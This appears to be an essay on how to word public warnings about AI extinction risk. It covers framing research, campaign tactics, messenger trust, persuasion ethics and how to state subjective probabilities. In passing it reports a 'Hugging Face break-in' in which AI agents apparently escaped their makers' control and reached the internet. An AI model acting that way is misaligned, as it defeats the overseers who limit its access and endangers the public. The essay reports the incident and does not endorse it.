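Readers have no reason to attend a meeting about AI if they think it will spread no matter what they do. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, blames this belief partly on technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts. That idea leaves out the people who decide which systems to build and where to use them, so their choices seem inevitable. Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, argues that the public can use its numbers and spending power to influence those choices.

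Devlin also led the research behind King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), for which the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults in June 2026. The survey found that 42% deliberately limited their AI use, but 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Devlin quotes a respondent who pointed out that people who give up AI tools will still come up against AI elsewhere. For example, a patient who deletes a chatbot from her phone still can't stop her hospital from buying software that reads her scans.

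These findings support Devlin's case for collective action, but they are weaker evidence that a resistance movement already exists. The most common reason for limiting AI was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by preferring to keep working in the same way (22%). People who gave these reasons may not want to change how anyone else uses AI. Opinion is also moving slowly, with the share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits rising from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

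The blog post *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026) disputes the claim that AI has become too big to stop by pointing out that societies removed lead from petrol and asbestos from walls, even though people who profited from them fought back. It answers the objection that one person's refusal makes no difference by saying that one raindrop doesn't wear away a mountain either. It also cites Travis Rieder's book *Catastrophe Ethics* for the view that not having to do everything doesn't excuse doing nothing.

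The phase-out of leaded petrol shows that people can defeat a powerful industry and end the use of a widespread technology, but it doesn't show that governments would agree on a ban on superintelligence in time. Refiners had alternatives to lead, and countries could act one at a time. The United States began cutting lead in the 1970s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a ban that took half a century to reach the last country would be far too slow.

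A warning doesn't need to claim that people could make AI disappear. "AI is here to stay" may be true of spam filters and translation software, but that doesn't settle whether a school should buy an AI tutor or a company should train a system it can't control. Naming a particular use replaces a vague question about the future with one that people can answer at a meeting.

### What FrameWorks found

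The most extensive research on wording that makes people's role in AI visible is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that tests ways of explaining social issues. The guide mainly concerns bias and inequality rather than loss of control, but it begins with assumptions people hold that affect any warning about AI. FrameWorks calls these assumptions "mindsets" and notes that one person can hold several at once.

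- *AI as innovation.* People see technology as a helpful tool and therefore as basically good, which makes its harms harder to notice.
- *AI versus humans.* People see AI as humanity's opponent, which will take jobs and make everyone lazier. They overlook the people who design and use it, and so believe that it is more independent than it is.
- *AI as a consumer product.* People think of AI as something that some can afford and others can't, even when public agencies use it to make decisions about them.
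- *Bad actors, not rigged systems.* People assume that AI is objective, so they blame its harms on individual users rather than on companies or the market, and see less need for regulation.

The second mindset supports the usual criticism that independent-threat framing hides the people involved. But the first and last mindsets show that tool framing can also weaken support for collective remedies. If AI is a useful tool that a few people abuse, the obvious answer is to punish those people. Telling readers that companies choose how to build and sell this tool gives them more reason to want rules for the companies.

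FrameWorks tested possible wordings in 100 short interviews, six focus groups with 36 people in all, a pilot survey of 250 people and three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. In the experiments, some people read one of 32 messages for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. Then they all answered the same questions. The methods supplement gives figures for the messages behind some of the recommendations, including these:

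| Message | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI "echoes" society's biases | No significant change |
| AI "echoes" the biases and interests of powerful people | 6.5% more agreement that biased generative AI causes harm |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | 4.0% less agreement that AI is unbiased |
| People are involved at every stage, in two versions | 4.4% and 6.2% less agreement that AI doesn't need humans, though only one change met the usual standard of significance |

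The best general lesson for a warning about AI is to describe the people involved at each stage, including those who choose the data, design the system, test it and use its results. FrameWorks also recommends appealing to justice and giving real examples, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because past arrest records came from heavier policing there. In interviews, messages about power led people to suggest remedies such as industry regulation and open data. FrameWorks also tested appeals to fairness and rights, and comparisons of AI to a shredder and to data mining, but left them out of its final advice. It published no figures for these messages, so readers of the supplement can't tell whether they failed or only did less well than others.

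FrameWorks asked people whether the government, companies and "we, as a society" could reduce bias in AI, and whether they supported various policies. These answers matter most for collective efficacy, but the published results include no survey figures for them. Several messages described a better future that people could create together, but FrameWorks did not recommend them. The research therefore shows that wording can slightly improve people's understanding of who is behind AI, but not that this understanding makes them believe they can change anything. With 32 messages and many questions, a few of the statistically significant results may also be due to chance.

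One of FrameWorks' recommendations could make a warning about loss of control less accurate. It is to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then add that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, people who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured and began to see AI as something humans can control. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants people to focus on present injustices.

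But an AI doesn't have to be conscious to escape its makers' control, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. FrameWorks finished its survey experiments in March 2023, when most people knew AI as a program that answered questions or recommended films, so the definition omits what agents now do. A writer can keep the part about human involvement and drop the reassurance: "People decide what an AI agent can access, how to test it and whether to release it, but they don't always know what it will do."

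### Choose a request that could work

Campaigners have recently asked the public to sign statements, contact legislators, oppose data centres and boycott products. They have seldom been able to measure what each request achieved, because a politician may change course for several reasons. But the public record shows what happened afterwards.

| Request | Example | What followed | What remains uncertain |
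|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement | More than 134,000 people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence | Leading companies continued developing more capable AI | Whether the signatures made later action easier |
| Contact a legislator | Campaigners opposed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate dropped it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 | How much public messages added to pressure from governors and attorneys general |
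| Oppose a data centre | Residents of Tucson, Arizona, objected to Project Blue | The city council rejected it in August 2025, and the developer then pursued it outside the city | Whether local victories reduce the total amount built |
| Refuse a product | 42% of British adults in the King's College London survey limit their use of AI | No known change in how companies train or test AI | Whether refusal would work if enough people did it for the same stated reason |

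Signing a petition takes seconds, so it suits readers who have just learned about the danger. A petition's main use may be to show them and others how many people agree. It is more likely to matter if the organisers use it to recruit people for something harder, or present it to an official who is about to decide.

The Senate vote is the best example here for a warning about AI because it had a clear target and deadline. But the public was only one source of pressure. Republican governors wanted to protect their states' powers, and attorneys general from both parties opposed the plan. Anyone who cites the vote should credit this coalition rather than claim that phone calls won it. The vote also didn't settle the issue, since President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December.

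Opposition to data centres has produced some of the most visible results. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In Tucson, residents worried about water and electricity, and the developer later proposed a cooling system that would use much less water. This was a gain for people worried about water, but it did nothing to make AI agents easier to control. A writer who recommends opposing data centres to reduce the risk of extinction needs to explain how blocking one site would slow AI development when the company can build elsewhere.

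Refusing a product is the easiest request for one person to carry out, but also the hardest to connect to a decision. Euronews (2026) named QuitGPT among the movements starting to form against AI. A company that loses customers has a reason to change, but it may not know whether they left over safety, privacy or price. Boycott organisers can solve this by making one demand and telling the company what would end the boycott. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* recommends refusing AI and urging others to do the same, but admits that people are not about to stop using it.

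Devlin offers lawsuits as another example of people taking a stand, and some have had clear results. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. But those authors had already suffered a harm that a court could measure in money. Nobody can seek compensation after extinction, so anyone warning about that danger has to ask for rules in advance.

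### When hope fails

Hope can make people complacent. In experiments that Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding published in 2016, people read either encouraging or discouraging news about progress in reducing carbon emissions. The encouraging news made them more hopeful, but it also made climate change seem less risky and less distressing. Because motivation to reduce emissions was linked only weakly to hope and more strongly to distress, the encouraging news motivated people less than the discouraging news did.

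Van Zomeren and colleagues describe a theory that could explain similar reactions to good news about AI. People who are too confident that their side will win may expect change to come whether or not they help. Roniger's hopeful article made regulation seem more effective, but hope was also associated with less support for a pause. Anyone sharing good news should therefore also mention what remains undone: "Our state now makes AI companies publish their safety plans. It still doesn't make anyone check whether the companies follow them."

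A warning can also base its hope on a remedy that is too small for the danger. A leaflet that warns of human extinction and then recommends turning off AI summaries in a web browser will make attentive readers doubt either the danger or the writer. Small steps are fine for small problems, and changing a privacy setting does protect some of a person's data. For a larger danger, a small step must plausibly lead to a bigger one. A letter supporting independent inspections, for example, could lead to a law that creates an inspectorate with the power to stop a release. Even that might not be enough for a superintelligence, and the writer should say so.

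One notorious small remedy from the Cold War was *Duck and Cover*, a government film that American schools began showing in 1952. In it, a cartoon turtle taught children to drop and shield themselves from an atomic explosion. The advice could help people far from the blast. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, a teacher told her pupils to get under their desks, and they escaped the flying glass that cut her. But ducking could not save children close to an atomic explosion, and the film gave parents no way to make a nuclear war less likely.

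Nine years later, in November 1961, tens of thousands of American women joined demonstrations across the country organised by Women Strike for Peace. They wanted governments to end nuclear testing, which had put radioactive strontium in children's milk, and this was something governments could do. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, gave much of the credit to the women and other campaigners, although the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both sides into negotiating. The treaty allowed underground tests and left thousands of weapons in place, but it greatly reduced fallout.

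## Choose who delivers the warning

A nurse, a professor and the head of an AI company could give the same warning and leave different impressions. When the company head says "Our next model may be impossible to control", listeners may take it as a confession, a boast about the model or a plea for rules that would burden rivals.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, faced this suspicion after publicly supporting Jacob Coxon. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His post appeared weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or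 "fear marketing".

### The charge that doom sells

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a warning of extinction can be sincere and still help to sell AI. AI companies need investors and customers to believe that the technology is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and few claims make a product sound more powerful than that it could end civilisation. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that it can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to advertise.

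This version accuses nobody of lying, so evidence of sincerity can't refute it. But Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies therefore seem to prefer a friendlier pitch in advertising to customers. Any sales benefit from talk of doom probably comes from investors, who may care more than customers do about how powerful the technology will become.

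In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes the broader accusation that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Ball is dismayed that journalists asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". That criticism is fair, because a forecast of extinction depends on knowledge of epidemics, armies and how governments behave in a crisis, and someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of these subjects.

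Ball's history of the idea fits less well with the claim that the industry imposed it. That history includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom was selling AI.

Critics also accuse companies of using fear to get the regulation they want. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. A large company can easily afford a licence that would keep a start-up out of the market. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects that companies want to avoid regulation instead. American cigarette companies responded to evidence against smoking in 1953 by calling for more research, and Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies protect themselves by flooding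 the debate with possible future risks. If so, companies have a motive to talk about extinction, which critics say distracts from present harms.

A company could want both licences for future models and few rules for the products it sells now. Readers can find out by checking whom its proposed rules would bind. Even a rule that favours large companies may be a good one. Testing a new medicine costs far more than most small firms can afford, but few patients would want governments to stop requiring it.

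### Replies to the charge

If warnings of extinction were good for business, more companies would make them. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked technology executives' public statements for *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Among the heads of the largest technology companies at the time, only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea "overhyped", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had become more optimistic in public as their companies grew, but both have since called for slower development.

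Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The companies' opposition also counts against the simplest version of the regulation charge, though they may still have wanted weaker rules that they had helped to write.

The economist Noah Smith (2026) doubts that warnings of doom appeal to customers. He imagines a salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly but leaves the whole family unable to work and has a 2–25% chance of destroying the human race. Most people would turn him down. The joke is a good answer to the idea that fear sells chatbots to households, but it doesn't show how an investor would react.

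Insiders can also know things that nobody else does because, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, AI companies work with models they have not released. OpenAI staff, for instance, saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But seeing what a model did is different from knowing how likely AI is to kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton puts that chance at 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his estimate alongside the 99.99% given by the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A writer should treat an insider as a witness to what the systems do, and present any probability as that person's opinion.

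Some people have given up jobs or risked money to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. A sacrifice like that is strong evidence that the speaker believes the warning, but much weaker evidence that the warning is true, because people have given up everything for false beliefs.

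Scientists outside the companies have reached similar conclusions. Yoshua Bengio stayed in academia while many colleagues joined technology companies, and he has become one of the best-known people to warn of extinction. His agreement makes the idea harder to dismiss as marketing. But Bengio and Hinton come from the same small field, so their views aren't independent of each other. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks AI is much less likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity. LeCun also founded an AI company, and Bengio founded a non-profit that raises money for safer AI.

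All these replies concern motive, which can't settle whether a claim is true. A locksmith who tells you that your back door doesn't lock wants to sell you a lock, but you can try the door yourself. The speaker's interests matter more when the audience can't check the claim. Outside investigators read the messages from the Hugging Face agents, so a writer can describe that break-in without asking readers to trust OpenAI completely, but nobody outside a company can check a remark about an unreleased model in the same way.

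### Reassurance can be a sales pitch too

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train large AI models. When a *New Yorker* writer expressed dread about AI in 2023, Huang replied that it was "no different than how microwaves work" and that all it did was process data. Believing this gives customers less reason to hesitate before buying and legislators less reason to regulate. Lovely also cites a book in which Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

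Executives may switch from alarm to reassurance when it suits them. Gizmodo calls the industry's early warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction" and complains that the same executives now tell everyone to calm down. A company's past statements are therefore worth reading alongside its latest one.

Campaigners and critics have interests as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where video creators who usually covered subjects such as romance novels and climate change got advice on warning their followers about rogue AI. Groups worried about losing control of AI were recruiting them. Teaching people to explain a danger is fine, but followers who think a favourite book reviewer took up the subject on their own would want to know about the event. Critics of the warnings also compete for readers, and Serazio's article mentions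 his own book.

| Speaker | Likely to know more about | Could gain if people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company | What its unreleased models do | Higher share prices, or a name for candour |
| Company that calls AI a tool | How customers use its products | Sales, and less blame when something goes wrong |
| University scientist | Whether the technical argument holds up | Research money and attention |
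| Campaign group | The law it proposes | Donations and members |
| Critic of the warnings | Harms in the critic's own field | Readers, speaking fees and book sales |
| Nurse, teacher or truck driver | What AI has changed at work | Protection for that job |

Everyone in the table could gain something, so a rule of ignoring interested speakers would leave nobody to listen to.

### How far people trust AI companies

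Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published in autumn 2026, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share at three in five. In research by the Seismic Foundation, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

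In a 2023 survey commissioned by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, then a new think tank, 82% of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). A government spokesperson may not do much better. In an interview about surveys of AI experts and the public, Wiblin notes that neither group trusts companies or the government to regulate AI.

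People don't distrust every company in an industry equally. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in an American ranking of 100 well-known brands by reputation. Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic almost the same, but their ratings of OpenAI were 12 points apart. Anthropic had just refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, so its rank may have had little to do with its willingness to warn about AI.

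AI scientists are not a safe choice either. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center between 2023 and 2025 found that Americans viewed them more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that the main reason was concern about unintended consequences of their research. People who distrust AI scientists for that reason might still believe one who says the research is dangerous, because the warning matches their own concern.

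All these polls ask about companies or professions in general. People who don't trust a company to regulate itself can still believe it when it admits a fault.

### What messenger experiments found

Changing the messenger made almost no difference in the most relevant experiment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Two texts explained how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two warned that it could use as much electricity as a whole country. The texts in each pair had almost identical wording, but one cited scientific research as its source and the other cited a news article.

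Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the rating.

| Message | Credited to science | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI could save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI could use a country's worth of electricity | −28.4 | −30.4 |

What the text said moved opinion by up to 30 points, while its source made a difference of two points at most. The negative texts also increased support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by about 5 points. Brodeur and colleagues found a clear difference between messengers on only one of more than a dozen questions, which asked whether people would prefer a fridge with AI. With that many questions, one such result could easily be luck. (A sentence in their discussion reads as if the messenger did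 matter, but it contradicts their results and has probably lost a "not".)

An earlier study by Hafner and colleagues compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, and found that the messenger did not affect households' choice of heating either.

These results are a good reason to spend more time on the message than on finding a famous professor to sign it. They are weaker evidence about warnings from AI companies, because the scientist and the journalist were unnamed and neither stood to gain from the claim. The two differed much less than a nurse and the head of OpenAI would.

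A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams comes closer to the problem of self-interest. Students read arguments about the power of the courts from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should have less power. When he argued that they should have more, which was against his own interest, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

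Whether an AI executive gets the same benefit depends on how the audience thinks a warning affects sales. People who called Hubinger's post a blunder assumed it would hurt Anthropic, which should have made it more believable, while those who called it marketing assumed it would help the company.

Political loyalty may matter too. In the July focus groups by Engagious, warnings from the company heads Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives. A better speaker for that audience might be someone it already admires. In 2021 researchers led by Bradley Larsen ran YouTube advertisements in about a thousand randomly chosen American counties, showing Donald Trump recommending COVID-19 vaccines. They estimated that the advertisements led to about 100 extra vaccinations per county. They did not run the same advertisement with another speaker, so nobody knows how much of the effect was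 due to Trump.

No published experiment seems to have compared an AI company employee, an academic and a community figure giving the same warning about losing control of AI. Advice to use "trusted local voices" is sensible when those people are talking about their own work or town, but it is still a guess that the advice applies to warnings about extinction.

### Introduce the speaker before the claim

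People may remember a claim after they have forgotten who made it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles credited to either a trusted or a distrusted source. An article on nuclear submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed far more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) calls this the "sleeper effect", in which a message from an untrustworthy source gains credibility over time.

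A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that the effect was more likely when people learned about the source after the message. A writer who wants readers to weigh a company's interests should therefore mention those interests first, rather than in a note at the end.

It also helps to cite speakers with different interests side by side: "Evan Hubinger works on safety at Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, and puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, says 10–20% and calls all such figures guesses."

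## Stay within ethical limits

A persuasive message can still be unethical. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem to *Discover* magazine in 1989. As a scientist, he had promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and exception. But he also wanted to prevent disastrous climate change, and for that he needed media coverage, which meant offering "scary scenarios" and saying little about his doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find a balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

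People who quoted the interview often left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", though Simon later told the editor that the quotation was wrong. Schneider replied that he had recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with articles and books for anyone who wanted the caveats. MIRI's communications strategy (2024) similarly proposed a short book for the general public and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out.

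*The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) offers five principles for scientists in this position: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how they reached their conclusions, and a statement of how uncertain those conclusions are. Some of these matter in themselves and others only as means to an end, so scientists may sometimes give up a little of one to get more of another.

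Their example is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet estimate it. The report mentioned the omission, but a town planner who saw only the range might have built a sea wall too low. An AI company that published only the risks it could measure might mislead people in the same way, even if every figure was correct.

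### May someone who fears extinction lead with jobs?

Suppose a campaigner thinks extinction is the worst danger from AI, but knows that jobs came top in the Seismic Foundation's message test and extinction came last. The campaigner writes a leaflet about jobs.

In the campaigner's defence, the leaflet contains nothing false. AI can put people out of work, and they deserve a warning about that whatever else the campaigner fears. Every leaflet leaves things out. A dentist who wants a teenager to stop smoking may reasonably mention stained teeth before cancer. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their reasons for leading with everyday harms, and people who plan to deceive seldom do that.

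The objection is that the leaflet misleads readers about what they are joining. The dentist and the teenager both want the teenager to be healthy, but a truck driver who signs up to protect his job may not want to halt AI research. The campaign might also abandon him. If legislators offered strict tests for the most powerful models in exchange for dropping help for drivers, a campaigner who mainly feared extinction would be tempted to accept.

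Much depends on how far the writer goes in hiding the main concern.

| What the writer does | Is it honest? |
|---|---|
| Opens with jobs, then says that extinction is the greater worry | Yes |
| Writes only about jobs, to win a law that protects jobs | Yes, because readers get what the leaflet promises |
| Writes only about jobs, to recruit people for a halt to AI research | No, because readers don't know what they are supporting |
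| Tells a reporter who asks that extinction isn't a concern | No, this is a lie |

The same limits apply to someone who mainly cares about jobs and talks about extinction to get on television.

Trippenbach and colleagues come close to another limit when they recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that the death of Adam Raine, the teenager whose family sued OpenAI, may make people think such deaths are more common than they are. They still recommend stories like his, "regardless of how common they may be". One death can be reason enough to demand safeguards, but a writer who expects a story to mislead readers about how common such deaths are should include the numbers, or say that nobody knows them.

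### MIRI's case for candour

MIRI openly calls on governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its strategy gives three reasons for being this blunt. First, many other groups already offer what MIRI calls a "watered-down version" of the message, though many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI doubts that a milder message could win such drastic measures.

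In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares says people find it "fishy" when a remedy is much too small for the danger. His example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. He says it more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, which was very little to ask for if its supporters thought everyone might die. A friend who had helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits the evidence fitted both views.

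He finds better evidence in the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised the book strongly while one gave qualified support. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment. The endorsements also came from a few prominent readers, while Seismic tested messages on a thousand ordinary Americans.

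All three of MIRI's reasons for candour are mainly about what works. If a better experiment showed that candour persuades fewer people, those reasons would be much weaker, and a campaigner would need an ethical reason to remain candid. One such reason is that the truck driver can't decide whether to support a campaign without knowing its aim.

### What "more than 10%" means

A writer can be open about a campaign's aim and still mislead people about the odds. One way would be to quote Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," without explaining that it refers to more capable systems that companies have yet to build. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

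Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something. An insurer can base a driver's 5% chance of an accident this year on accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks it is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten without looking.

People who use subjective probabilities are supposed to revise them as evidence arrives, using Bayes' theorem:

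new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true

Suppose two experts agree that an event like the Hugging Face break-in is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. One starts with a 5% chance of extinction, or odds of 5 to 95. The event raises those odds to 15 to 95, a chance of about 14%. The other starts at 0.4% and ends at about 1.2%. Both have applied the rule correctly to the same evidence, but their estimates still differ more than tenfold because they started so far apart.

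We can't check a forecast of human extinction against experience the way we can check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. But if humanity is still here in 2036, that will be consistent with both a 10% and a 1% chance of extinction by then.

### How far expert estimates differ

Two projects have collected estimates from many people. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections.

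| Who | What they judged | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median of 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median of 0.38% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
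| Geoffrey Hinton | AI killing everyone | 10–20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI killing everyone | 99.99% |

The surveys are old for such a fast-moving subject, and many participants may have changed their minds since the events of 2026. The rows also cover different outcomes and periods, so someone could give 3% for the century and 10% for permanent disempowerment without contradicting themselves.

Even so, the researchers' answers suggest that many of them had no settled estimate. The median was 5% when the question was about AI advances causing the disaster, and 10% when it specified that people would be unable to control the AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the change in wording apparently doubled the median.

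### Should a warning give a number at all?

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that Hubinger should have given the warning without the number. When most people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 could study earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but nobody has comparable evidence for extinction by AI. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare their beliefs, but considers it irresponsible to announce one to the public.

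Gold is right about how the number sounds, but readers who get no number will supply their own. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked his colleagues, who had all approved the phrase, what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "AI could kill everyone" is even vaguer, because "could" covers any probability above zero.

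Schneider's advice offers a compromise. He urged scientists who give probabilities to say which are objective and which are subjective, and to explain what each is based on. A fair statement also specifies the outcome and the date, and says how far other experts disagree:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. This is a personal judgement, and other specialists' estimates range from less than 1% to almost 100%.

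Those details easily get lost. Maxwell's headline dropped "more than", and the article's summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than". But a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it *will*, and Hubinger's post itself did not distinguish the two carefully.

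*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline in its headline. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the risk for that period. If Hubinger expects most of the danger to come later, as more capable systems arrive, the headline exaggerated the risk even more.

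### When a vivid outcome hides the odds

Giving a fair probability doesn't help readers who ignore it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it "probability neglect" when an outcome is so vivid that people hardly consider how likely it is. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a short, painful electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

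| What might happen | Would pay to avoid a 1% chance | Would pay to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the students could lose money, their answers roughly followed the odds. When they faced a shock, they said they would pay only $3 more to avoid a risk 99 times as large. However, the effect may not be very general. A large replication project published in 2018 failed to reproduce a related experiment by the same researchers, in which people chose between money and a kiss from a film star.

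Extinction is about as vivid as an outcome can be. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026), an engineer who builds computers, translates Hubinger's estimate into a greater than 10% chance that a newborn will die because of AI before starting middle school, to show how extreme the claim is. The arithmetic is correct, and the comparison helps readers understand how long a decade is. But it also makes them picture a dead child, and a parent who does so might react to a 0.4% chance the same way as to a 40% chance.

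Fear of a small probability can be reasonable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average, since the world has over eight billion people. A reader who does that calculation and is still worried has considered the odds, whereas probability neglect means not caring whether the figure is 0.1% or 10%. Writers can discourage it by also stating the chance of avoiding disaster, since "one chance in ten of disaster, and nine in ten of avoiding it" is harder to misread than the first half alone.

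### Fear that informs and fear that bypasses judgement

Sunstein has also proposed defining an attempt to influence people as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect and deliberate. A frightening warning isn't necessarily manipulative by this definition. Someone who hears that the building is on fire and feels nothing has probably not understood. The fear is part of understanding the danger, and it goes away if the alarm turns out to be false.

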